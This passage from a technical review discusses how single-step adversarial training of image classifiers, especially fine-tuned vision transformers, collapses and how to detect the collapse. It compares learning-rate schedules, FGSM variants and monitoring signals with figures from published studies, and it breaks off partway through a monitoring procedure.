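It isn't clear what made the cyclic schedule worse. Salmani and colleagues suspect that the learning rate rose too slowly. For Blacksmith, they gave one of the two operations a cyclic schedule and the other a trapezoidal one, which rises faster, and they credit the faster rise with preventing collapse. Their text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which operation got which schedule. They report no experiment that changes only the speed of the rise.

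*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) recommends nearly the opposite for adversarial fine-tuning from normally trained weights. Its "slow start, fast decay" schedule begins with a low learning rate, raises it smoothly over the first few epochs and then cuts it quickly. The slow start is meant to let the network learn from adversarial images without forgetting what it learned from clean ones, and the fast decay is meant to leave it little time to overfit. A schedule could achieve both aims and still allow the collapse that occurs in single-step training.

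The size of the learning rate may matter more than the shape of its schedule. Blacksmith's schedules both peaked at 0.2, but Salmani and colleagues give no rates for the standard attacks. If the cyclic runs with those attacks also peaked at 0.2, their average rate over 30 epochs was 0.1. Zhao and Bagchi, who started from robust weights, used a multi-step schedule with much smaller rates. By default, a 20-epoch run on CIFAR-10 had five epochs at 0.05, ten at 0.005 and five at 0.0005. Its rates sum to about 0.3 over all epochs, compared with 3 for the cyclic schedule if it peaked at 0.2.

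A tenfold difference in learning rate matters when comparing ordinary and robust weights because, if the mixed-Hessian explanation is right, small updates could keep single-step training stable from either. Zhao and Bagchi tuned the rate for each setting, so some of their runs may have used other values. No study seems to have tried their schedule with FGSM from ordinary weights, or a cyclic schedule from robust ones.

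A high learning rate alone does not ruin ordinary weights. Mo and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1 for about 35 of 40 epochs and still got a robust ViT-B, although they trained with PGD-10 and limited gradient size.

### Schedules when training from random weights

Multi-step schedules have a worse reputation than cyclic ones for training convolutional networks from random weights, mainly because people use them for longer runs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes 25 runs of RS-FGSM with different seeds, on a multi-step schedule planned for 100 epochs. Each run stopped when it collapsed. Many of the stopped networks were still more robust than networks trained on the usual short cyclic schedule, so the longer schedule had the potential for greater robustness, but training didn't remain stable long enough to reach it.

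Salmani and colleagues gave every run 30 epochs, so length can't explain their result. The two studies suggest that a short cyclic run from random weights avoids catastrophic overfitting because it is short, not because its schedule is cyclic. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) supports this, reporting that plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a cyclic rate still ended with 93.22% clean accuracy and no robustness to the stronger attacks. Like Salmani and colleagues, the paper found CIFAR-100 harder to stabilize, and Kim and colleagues' method of checking points along the attack step could not prevent a collapse there.

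The length of the attack step also interacts with the schedule. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with RS-FGSM on a multi-step schedule and varied the step size. Training collapsed when the step was longer than ε at ε = 8/255, and when it was longer than ε/2 at ε = 16/255. The limit was 8/255 in both cases, which suggests that the step's absolute length matters more than its ratio to ε. The usual step of 1.25ε exceeds this limit at ε = 8/255, although Wong and colleagues had used it successfully in short runs.

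Salmani and colleagues found that step size had a milder effect on PGD-2. When they cut each step from ε to ε/2, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.5% to 43.5% at ε = 8 and from 27.9% to 30.5% at ε = 12. Clean accuracy rose too, by nearly four points at ε = 8.

### Failure from exploding gradients

A poor training setup can also ruin an adversarially trained transformer without any catastrophic overfitting. Mo and colleagues found this when they removed gradient clipping, which shrinks any weight gradient g that is too long before the update:

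$$g\leftarrow\frac{g}{\max(1,\ \|g\|_2)}$$

They trained with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, starting from ordinary ImageNet weights, and tested with AutoAttack.

| Network | With clipping, clean | With clipping, AutoAttack | Without clipping, clean | Without clipping, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.53% | 48.33% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| DeiT-S | 84.13% | 47.26% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Swin-B | 83.75% | 45.28% | 82.42% | 44.90% |
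| ResNet-50 | 83.14% | 49.19% | 82.47% | 49.02% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 85.98% | 51.05% | 86.09% | 51.33% |

Without clipping, the gradients of ViT-B and DeiT-S exploded at the start of training. Both networks then scored exactly 10% on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, as a network does when it gives every image the same label. The same thing happened on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Swin-B and the two convolutional networks barely needed clipping.

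This failure is easy to distinguish from catastrophic overfitting because the network can't classify even clean images, so attacks don't change its accuracy. The failure also occurs under multi-step training. Salmani and colleagues don't mention clipping, but their failed seeds can't have ended in this state, because they scored close to 0% under attack instead of the 10% this failure produces.

Mo and colleagues saw the same 10% with one combination of optimizer and schedule. They compared SGD, which follows the gradient directly, with AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight and is the usual choice for training transformers without attacks.

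| Optimizer and schedule | ViT-B, clean | Swin-B, clean | ViT-B, AutoAttack | Swin-B, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, multi-step | 83.16% | 83.36% | 49.06% | 46.89% |
| SGD, cyclic | 83.06% | 81.83% | 48.91% | 45.46% |
| AdamW, multi-step | 80.76% | 10.00% | 46.76% | 10.00% |
| AdamW, cyclic | 78.67% | 78.33% | 46.16% | 45.20% |

With SGD, the choice of schedule changed robust accuracy by 0.15 points for ViT-B and 1.4 points for Swin-B. In Salmani and colleagues' experiment, it changed the result for RS-FGSM by 43 points. A cyclic rate is therefore not especially harmful to a pretrained transformer when the training attack is strong. It seems to be dangerous only with a weak attack.

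### Suboptimal transfer

In suboptimal transfer, the network learns the new task late or never. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues named the problem in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They fully fine-tuned six networks with non-robust pretrained weights on five datasets for 50 epochs. They trained with seven steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, and tested the final checkpoints with ten steps.

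Attacking at the full budget from the first epoch delayed learning. At ε = 4, accuracy on clean validation images began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and only after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. Without attacks, it rose from the first epoch. The longer the delay, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. Even ε = 1 could lower clean accuracy by up to 14 points.

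The remedy is to start without attacks and raise the budget gradually, so that at epoch t it is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{t-12}{25}\right)\right)$$

The network therefore spends about a quarter of the run learning the task on clean images, half of it under growing attacks and the last quarter at the full budget. This made a very large difference on the harder datasets. At ε = 8, the results include:

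| Network and dataset | Fixed ε, clean | Fixed ε, robust | Gradual ε, clean | Gradual ε, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 44.95% | 19.52% | 72.86% | 26.89% |
| ViT-B, Dogs | 8.64% | 2.88% | 56.86% | 5.79% |
| ViT-B, Cars | 3.60% | 2.00% | 68.10% | 9.00% |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 68.87% | 38.10% | 80.27% | 38.67% |
| Swin-B, Dogs | 46.05% | 11.08% | 60.49% | 8.73% |
| Swin-B, Cars | 13.20% | 5.60% | 78.00% | 23.50% |
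| CLIP ViT-B, Cars | 3.00% | 2.50% | 84.70% | 38.60% |

Clean accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, and robust accuracy improved in 27. At ε = 4, robust accuracy improved in only 21 combinations, so the gain is mostly in clean accuracy when the attack is mild.

The perturbation budget ε has to increase gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained Swin-B on Cars without attacks for 12 epochs and then switched straight to ε = 4, clean accuracy dropped to 1.9% and never recovered. Raising ε steadily over the whole run, with no attack-free phase, gave 82.3% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, close to the main schedule's 84.7% and 43.2%. Raising it earlier and somewhat faster than the main schedule, from epoch 5 to epoch 25, gave the highest robust accuracy (48.6%) but lower clean accuracy (81.1%).

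Mo and colleagues' warm-ups may work for a similar reason, since they weaken the attack in the early epochs. They either erase part of each perturbation or block part of the gradient through the attention layers. The gains for ViT-B were small, but for ConViT-B, a transformer with some built-in preference for nearby pixels, erasing perturbations raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.5% to 85.5% and AutoAttack accuracy from 34.2% to 49.3%.

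In suboptimal transfer, unlike catastrophic overfitting, clean accuracy is poor from the start and the network has no earlier robustness to lose. Suboptimal transfer also occurs when the training attack takes seven steps. Both problems could still occur in the same experiment. Some of Salmani and colleagues' N-FGSM runs ended with low clean accuracy and moderate robustness, which looks more like suboptimal transfer, while other runs lost all robustness.

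Nobody seems to have tested gradient clipping or a gradual increase in ε as a remedy in single-step fine-tuning. Increasing ε gradually might help, because a single-step attack is more accurate at small budgets and the network would spend fewer epochs at the budgets where collapse is more likely. But the network would still train at the full budget for the last 13 of 50 epochs, which is long enough for a collapse. A network that has learned the task well may also have more curvature in its loss, so fixing suboptimal transfer could make a collapse more likely.

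Robust weights largely remove the need for this remedy. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried it on robust networks from the collection that Zhao and Bagchi used. Clean accuracy rose, but robustness often fell. For the robust ViT-B on Aircraft at ε = 4, clean accuracy rose from 63.0% to 63.5% while robust accuracy fell from 43.3% to 34.8%.

### Random starts, noise and masked pixels

Attack initialization determines where the attack computes its gradient. RS-FGSM and N-FGSM add noise to the image before computing the gradient, and N-FGSM's larger noise also makes the training images noisier.

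Li and colleagues tried deleting information instead of adding noise. They set a random share of the pixels to zero, using a mask M, and computed the FGSM step on what remained:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{mask}}=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(f_\theta(x\odot M),y)\big)$$

Here the gradient is taken with respect to the masked image x ⊙ M. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a PreActResNet-18 trained from random weights needed a mask of at least 30% to avoid collapse. With a 10% or 20% mask, it lost its robustness shortly before the end of training. With a 30% mask, it reached 48.5% accuracy under PGD-50-10, about three points more than with RS-FGSM.

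People had assumed that random starts work because they are different every time. To test this, Li and colleagues gave each image one mask at the beginning and kept it for the whole run. Training was still stable, although it now took a mask of 40% instead of 30%. They did the same with noise, giving each image a fixed random start:

| Initialization | Drawn anew each time | Fixed for each image |
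|---|---|---|
| Mask, 30% of pixels | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Mask, 40% of pixels | 47.9% | 47.2% |
| Mask, 50% of pixels | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Random noise (RS-FGSM) | 45.4% | 45.2% |

The random mask therefore doesn't have to be redrawn, though redrawing it lets a smaller mask work. With a fixed mask, the method is plain FGSM on a permanently altered dataset. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues similarly found that removing high-frequency detail from the images stopped a collapse at the same budget. Their filter did not help at ε = 16, whereas Li and colleagues still got 20.4% there with random masks and 19.1% with fixed ones.

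Masks worked much worse on a larger network. A WideResNet-34-10 needed 70% of the pixels masked to remain stable at ε = 8, and it reached only 34.4% with random masks and 23.5% with fixed ones, compared with 51.2% with GradAlign. Masking that many pixels probably left too little of the image to learn from.

Li and colleagues tested masks only on convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, scattered missing pixels would affect nearly every patch. Wu and colleagues stabilized their ImageNet runs by dropping whole patches instead, and Mo and colleagues' warm-up leaves the image itself intact. A pretrained transformer would also have to adapt to masked images unlike any in its pretraining, so Li and colleagues' results may not carry over to fine-tuning.

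### FGSM variants with pretrained weights

If a random start or GradAlign protects a network from collapse, it should help most where plain FGSM is unstable. Zhao and Bagchi compared all three methods using the robust Swin-B on Caltech256 at ε = 8, where plain FGSM was already stable. They recorded each run's highest robust accuracy under PGD-10.

| Tuning method | FGSM | RS-FGSM | GradAlign | Time, FGSM | Time, GradAlign |
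|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.13% | 49.36% | 49.64% | 231 min | 328 min |
| Linear probing | 52.21% | 52.07% | 52.40% | 139 min | 237 min |
| BitFit | 55.50% | 55.21% | 55.80% | 199 min | 296 min |
| Adapters | 56.86% | 56.47% | 56.88% | 198 min | 298 min |
| Average | 53.68% | 53.28% | 53.68% | 192 min | 290 min |

RS-FGSM took the same time as plain FGSM and was 0.4 points less robust on average. GradAlign matched FGSM's robustness but took 51% longer. Zhao and Bagchi conclude that these additions are unnecessary when the weights are robust. Their conclusion is reasonable at ε = 8, but they did not repeat the comparison at ε = 12, where full fine-tuning with plain FGSM collapsed, so they did not test whether a random start or GradAlign extends the safe range of ε.

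GradAlign added 97 to 100 minutes with every tuning method, almost exactly the time one more attack step would take, so a developer could run PGD-2 instead. The increase is surprisingly small, given that GradAlign made training from random weights about three times slower. If the penalty influenced these runs less than intended, the close match with plain FGSM would be less informative.

With ordinary weights, the variants gave very unequal results in Salmani and colleagues' multi-step runs. From ε = 8 alone, it would be easy to conclude that the random start made the difference, but the order changes with the budget:

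| CIFAR-10, multi-step | ε = 8 | ε = 10 | ε = 12 | ε = 14 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.93% | 22.63% | 19.93% | 11.17% | 16.43% |
| RS-FGSM | 43.23% | 8.87% | 18.03% | 16.33% | 7.60% |
| N-FGSM | 31.40% | 26.27% | 24.19% | 20.84% | 21.28% |

On CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM beat plain FGSM at ε = 8 and 14 and lost to it at the other three budgets. On CIFAR-100, it never had a meaningful lead. These averages mostly reflect how many of the three seeds happened to collapse, so they give little reason to think that a random start protects ordinary weights. The evidence for N-FGSM is stronger on CIFAR-10, where it did best at the four largest budgets, but some of its seeds also collapsed at ε = 8 and 10.

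Salmani and colleagues left GradAlign out of this comparison because it takes longer than PGD-2 and because a developer could add its penalty to any attack. As a result, there is no evidence on whether keeping the loss locally linear would prevent a collapse from ordinary weights, the case where testing the local-linearity explanation matters most.

### How the stabilizers rank from random weights

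*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao) compares more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions, though only on convolutional networks trained from scratch. Every run lasts 100 epochs, with a learning rate that rises and falls once, and each method gets three seeds. A selection of the AutoAttack results:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
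| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |
| RS-FGSM | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 min |
| ZeroGrad | 45.9% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |

ZeroGrad ignores the smallest gradient entries when it builds the perturbation. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved from earlier attacks. LIET removes label information, which fits the idea that perturbations can leak the label. FGSM-PGI and LIET both come within a point of PGD in well under half the time. N-FGSM does almost as well as GradAlign in a third of the time, and does better on Tiny-ImageNet.

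Some of the robustness comes from weight averaging, which smooths the weights over many updates. PGD reached 44.3% on CIFAR-10 without it, six points lower than with it. This difference is larger than the gap between N-FGSM and the best method in the table, so a developer might gain more from averaging than from switching between the better stabilizers.

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a set of validation images, so a run can collapse later and still get a good score. Plain FGSM's 37.3% therefore doesn't show that it avoided collapse. The ranking measures how robust a network can become before any collapse, and is less useful for judging which methods prevent it.

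Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 can also select a network with almost no real robustness. ELLE, the local-linearity penalty that Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed, averaged 47.2 ± 8.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 but 32.5 ± 25.3% under AutoAttack. Those spreads imply that one seed's selected checkpoint had only about 3% under AutoAttack, although no seed was below about 37% under PGD-50.

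## Detecting the collapse in a fine-tuning run

Training scripts usually log training loss and clean accuracy, but neither reliably reveals a collapse. Running a small multi-step attack at regular intervals does, and saving the weights at each check means that only the training since the last good checkpoint is lost. Some internal network measurements change earlier and take less computation, but researchers have tested most of them only on convolutional networks.

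### The PGD check

Wong and colleagues ran PGD-5 on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the weights from before the drop. One batch is enough because the drop is so large. For a network with 45% robust accuracy, the standard error on 128 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{128}}\approx 4.4\ \text{points},$$

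while a collapse typically removes around 40 points.

This check raised final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 38.86% with plain FGSM and to 40.38% with the double-length step. But both runs had only about 71% clean accuracy, and the best run that never collapsed had higher clean and robust accuracy. Judging by their training times, the two runs stopped around epochs 19 and 22 of 30, when the cyclic learning rate was still above half its peak. They missed the final phase of small updates, which probably explains much of the difference. Going back to the last good checkpoint and continuing with a stronger attack may work better than stopping.

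The check needs an attack strong enough to reveal the collapse. Pan's collapsed ResNet-18 scored 86% accuracy under a PGD-3 attack with steps of 2/255. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from the attack's starting point, less than the budget of 8/255.

Even PGD-10 can miss a collapse. One of Pan's checkpoints had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images, which looks healthy, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its FGSM accuracy was 74.0%, and a gap of 31 points between FGSM and PGD-10 is a reason for suspicion. (Gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.)

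Another of Pan's runs kept 59.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 to the end of training, but its test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and less than 8% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation images and that no measurement on them could have revealed the problem. This explanation is strange because the validation images were held out of training. Gradient masking could also account for some of the difference between the PGD-10 and PGD-50 results, since the attacks differ in length. Clean test accuracy was a visible symptom, at 92.6% compared with about 80% in the runs that stayed robust.

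Shortening the FGSM step is a quick way to confirm a suspected collapse, because once the gradient is available, each extra step length needs only one more forward pass. In a healthy network, accuracy falls as the budget grows. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed PreActResNet-18, trained at ε = 8, with FGSM at several budgets, and its accuracy rose from 38% at ε = 3 to 91% at ε = 5. The RS-FGSM network in the same comparison fell from 72% to 65%. The test is less useful as a warning, because Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that short steps became more damaging than long ones only after PGD accuracy had collapsed.

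### Comparing gradients

A PGD check detects lost robustness. Comparing gradients can show that the single step is becoming unreliable before much robustness is lost.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment uses a random point near the image. Teymourian and colleagues propose a variant called PertAlign, which compares the gradients at the two ends of the attack step:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'),y),\ \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'+\delta),y)\big)$$

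Here x′ is the point where the attack starts and δ is the step it takes. In the earlier sine example with ε = 6, the FGSM step goes past the maximum, so the slope is positive at the start and negative at the end, and PertAlign is −1. Gradient alignment at random points averages 1/3 in the same example, because two thirds of the budget still has a positive slope. PertAlign is therefore more sensitive to a problem in the direction the attack uses.

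For small steps, Teymourian and colleagues derive an approximation that relates PertAlign to the curvature of the loss:

$$1-\mathrm{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\big\|(Hv)_{\perp}\big\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where g is the gradient at the start, H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image, v is the direction of the step and α is its size. The symbol ⊥ marks the part of Hv at right angles to g. With the same curvature, doubling the step makes the misalignment four times as large.

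PertAlign takes almost no extra computation. The attack already computes the first of the two gradients it needs. The weight update already backpropagates through the network, so obtaining the second only requires continuing through one more layer to the image. This should also hold for full fine-tuning of a transformer, and for BitFit or adapters in every block. Linear probing is an exception because updating the head needs no gradients through the encoder, so PertAlign would require an additional backward pass.

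In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, about fifty batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. That is enough time for an automatic response, but not for a person watching a chart. Teymourian and colleagues also tracked three other measures, including the share of attacked images with a lower loss than the originals, and all three changed later. They report that PertAlign fell towards zero in every collapse they observed, but not how often it falls without one, which a developer would need to know before using it to stop a run. A single threshold probably won't work for every model, since PertAlign can drop to around 0.7 in ResNets but stayed close to 1 in the transformers they trained from scratch.

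The length of the input gradient can also be recorded without extra computation, but it is harder to interpret. Unlike a cosine, it has no natural scale, and it shrinks when a network simply becomes more confident in its correct answers. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* keeps a running average of the squared length for each image and takes shorter steps where that average is large. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments on PathMNIST, that method left a PreActResNet-18 with 1.7% accuracy under PGD-10, so adjusting the step to the gradient's length wasn't enough to prevent a loss of robustness there.

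### Attack distortion

When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the perturbation's entries ended up well inside the budget. On a robust network, most were near the edge. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, turn a similar observation into a measurement. They use the Frank-Wolfe attack, which averages sign steps instead of adding them up:

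$$\delta^{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)\,\delta^{t}+\gamma_t\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big),\qquad \text{distortion}=\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}$$

The weight γ is 1 for the first step, which makes that step identical to FGSM. If no gradient sign changes afterwards, every entry stays at plus or minus ε and the distortion is 1. When a sign does change, the old and new values partly cancel. After two steps, if a share q of the signs has changed, the distortion is

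$$\sqrt{1-4q\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 1/2 in the second step, this gives 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.84 when 30% do, so high distortion is a good sign despite the name.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Its robustness peaked around epoch 15 and began to collapse around epoch 23, when distortion also fell. More than 30% of the signs changed in collapsed networks, compared with as few as 10% in robust ones. The two-step attack fooled the network only 16% of the time, so its drop in distortion was a clearer sign of the collapse than its success rate.

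With plain FGSM, two-step distortion and PertAlign use the same pair of gradients, so a training script could log both with almost no extra computation. Two-step distortion counts the signs that differ between the gradients, and PertAlign measures the angle between them.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also use distortion to control the attack. Their method measures it on the first few batches of each epoch. If it is above a chosen threshold, the number of attack steps is halved for the rest of the epoch, and otherwise it rises by two. They compared this with fixed attacks by fine-tuning networks for 30 epochs from weights trained without attacks:

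| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Clean | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 78.38% | 35.97% | 11.1 min |
| PGD-2 | 83.42% | 44.12% | 15.3 min |
| Adaptive steps | 82.34% | 45.09% | 16.9 min |
| PGD-10 | 82.31% | 45.38% | 49.8 min |

The adaptive method nearly matched PGD-10 in a third of the time, but plain PGD-2 was only a point behind and slightly faster. These results are unusually relevant here because they come from fine-tuning, although the networks were apparently convolutional.

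### How far a perturbation grows between blocks

Salmani and colleagues devised a measurement for transformers while developing Blacksmith. They attack a batch of training images with PGD-30 and record how far the attack moves the output of each block. For the 12 blocks of ViT-B, they then compare the last block with the sixth:

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\big\|v_{12}^{\text{attacked}}-v_{12}^{\text{original}}\big\|_2}{\big\|v_{6}^{\text{attacked}}-v_{6}^{\text{original}}\big\|_2}$$

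A high ratio means the later blocks amplify the perturbation that remains after the first six. In the N-FGSM run that collapsed in epoch 8, the ratio jumped in the same epoch. The ratio stayed lower with PGD-10 than with PGD-2 or N-FGSM.

The ratio gives no advance warning, at least when measured once per epoch. Computing it also requires a PGD-30 attack, which already gives the robust accuracy on that batch. The ratio is more useful for studying where in the network a collapse happens than for detecting one.

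### Weight drift

Pan followed the collapse more closely than anyone else, and traces it to a drift of the weights that the training loss barely registers. While training the ResNet-18 with plain FGSM, Pan saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights w. The other was their exponential moving average, updated after every batch:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

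Across the 100 batches in which the current weights collapsed, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along all 12 lines tested in weight space. Along the six that ended in collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the last part of the line. No barrier of high loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, so almost nothing in the training loss pushes gradient descent back toward the robust weights.

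This explains why networks rarely recover on their own, but it is compatible with the other explanations of the collapse. The training loss depends on the FGSM attack, and a collapsed network resists FGSM, so we would expect a low loss at the collapsed end of the line under any of these explanations.

Pan's explanation for the robustness of the average is less convincing. If the weights drift at random, their movements largely cancel in an average. But Pan also says that the drift has a preferred direction in plain FGSM training, which is the method used in these measurements. A simpler explanation is that the average takes time to reflect new weights. After 100 batches, the weights from those batches make up only 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the average. It takes nearly 1,400 batches for new weights to make up half.

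Longer runs also support using a weight average as a recent backup, though the average can collapse too. Pan examined collapses in the published results of *FastAT Benchmark*. In 4 of the 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, and in the other seven it lasted to the end of training. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights in all nine runs that Pan could check.

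The decay rate needs adjusting for short fine-tuning runs. Twenty epochs on Flowers102 take about 320 updates. With Pan's decay rate, the starting weights, including an untrained classification head, would still make up 85% of the average at that point. Pan had to recompute the ResNet-18's batch normalization statistics before the averaged weights worked at all. Standard vision transformers don't need this step because they use layer normalization, which stores no such statistics.

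### How much warning there is

Pan repeated the experiment with more frequent measurements and compared the direction of the training attack with that of a PGD attack. The cosine similarity between the two directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. PGD-10 accuracy dropped only after that, over about 75 batches. With measurements taken once per epoch, the best statistics Pan tried gave a warning before only 3 of 11 collapses.

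The warning may come less than 200 batches before the collapse in some runs. In the experiment with checkpoints every 100 batches, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint and 0.00 at the next. Pan also smoothed the more detailed curves, which can make a drop look more gradual than it was.

Individual images lose their robustness at different times. Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be the ones that the network had classified with the smallest margins before the collapse. But monitoring only the low-margin images did not reveal the collapse any earlier than monitoring the average over all images.

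### Resetting to the average

Pan responds to a drop in robustness by replacing the current weights with their average. After each epoch, Pan measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images and resets the weights to this average if accuracy is more than eight points below the best so far. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and no more than five are allowed.

The eight-point threshold is based on the accuracy drops observed in the runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of each collapse was at least 9.6 points below. With a threshold of ten, that first epoch went undetected in one run, which reset an epoch later, when the average was already contaminated. The run finished with 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.61% when the threshold was eight.

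Pan developed the rule for a single-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. None collapsed with resets enabled, though only one of those four runs needed any, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Resetting that one run at a fixed epoch just before its collapse, without any detection, worked almost as well (49.99%), so the benefit comes from the averaged weights themselves. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

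The rule does not fix plain FGSM. The averaged weights gradually collapse along with the current weights, so each reset starts from a worse position. One run without the limits on resets triggered 68 in 100 epochs. With the limits, accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34%, about what the benchmark reports for plain FGSM when the best averaged checkpoint is kept. A developer who fine-tunes with FGSM can use the average as a backup, but should change the attack, budget or learning rate after restoring it.

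### What the check costs

The count of forward and backward passes also gives the cost of monitoring. An FGSM epoch needs two pairs of passes per training image, and a PGD-k check needs k pairs per checked image. For PGD-10 on 1,000 images, that gives

$$\frac{10\times 1{,}000}{2\times 50{,}000}=10\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10\times 1{,}000}{2\times 2{,}040}\approx 245\%$$

of an epoch on CIFAR-10 and Flowers102, respectively. (This leaves out the final forward pass that classifies the attacked images.) Smaller checks are much more affordable:

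| Check | Pairs of passes | Share of a CIFAR-10 epoch | Share of a Flowers102 epoch | Standard error at 45% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5, 128 images | 640 | 0.6% | 16% | 4.4 points |
| PGD-10, 128 images | 1,280 | 1.3% | 31% | 4.4 points |
| PGD-30, 128 images | 3,840 | 3.8% | 94% | 4.4 points |
| PGD-10, 1,000 images | 10,000 | 10% | 245% | 1.6 points |

Measured times are slightly more favourable. In Salmani and colleagues' runs with ViT-B on CIFAR-10, an FGSM epoch took about 477 seconds, and each further attack step added about 183 seconds. At that rate, PGD-10 on 1,000 images would take about 37 seconds, or 8% of the epoch. If the training set had only 2,040 images, the same evaluation would still take nearly twice as long as an epoch.

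On Flowers102, the larger check would use up most of the computation FGSM saves. An FGSM epoch plus the check takes 86% as many passes as an epoch of PGD-7 training, which rarely collapses. It makes more sense to check 128 images, or to check every few epochs. An epoch on this dataset is only 16 batches, so a collapse as fast as the one in Pan's ResNet-18 would take nearly five epochs.

On CIFAR-10, the same 10% could instead go to a PGD-10 check on 128 images every 50 batches. The accuracies would be noisier, but the check could detect a collapse that takes 75 batches before it finished.

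### Evidence on pretrained transformers

| Signal | Extra computation | When it changed | Evidence from fine-tuning pretrained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy | 5 to 10 gradients per checked image | As robustness fell | Zhao and Bagchi's curves for Swin-B |
| Gradient alignment at a random point | One gradient per image | About 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated | None |
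| PertAlign | Almost none | About 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated | None (transformers trained from scratch only) |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD | One PGD attack per check | 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell | Similarity at different budgets, not tracked during a collapse |
| Two-step distortion | One gradient per image, or almost none with plain FGSM | As robustness fell | None (apparently convolutional networks only) |
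| Growth between blocks | PGD-30 on one batch | In the epoch of the collapse | Salmani and colleagues' N-FGSM run with ViT-B |

Only PGD accuracy and the growth between blocks have been tracked in transformer runs that collapsed, and neither gives much warning. PertAlign is the obvious measure to test next, because logging it would add almost no overhead to an FGSM fine-tuning run. It might work less well when fine-tuning starts from ordinary weights. If the gradients are poorly aligned at the start, PertAlign would already be low, and a drop could not serve as a warning until the network had gained some robustness.

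### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure combines the checks that have worked with some precautions for fine-tuning:

1. **Set aside images for checking.** Use a fixed batch of training images and, if the dataset is large enough, about 1,000 validation images. Give the check its own random number generator. Pan found that adding measurements during training changed which runs collapsed, because they altered the sequence of random numbers.
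2. **Log three accuracies.** After each epoch, record clean, FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy on the same images, and save the weights. On a small dataset, use fewer images or check less often. Log PertAlign for every batch if the training code allows it.
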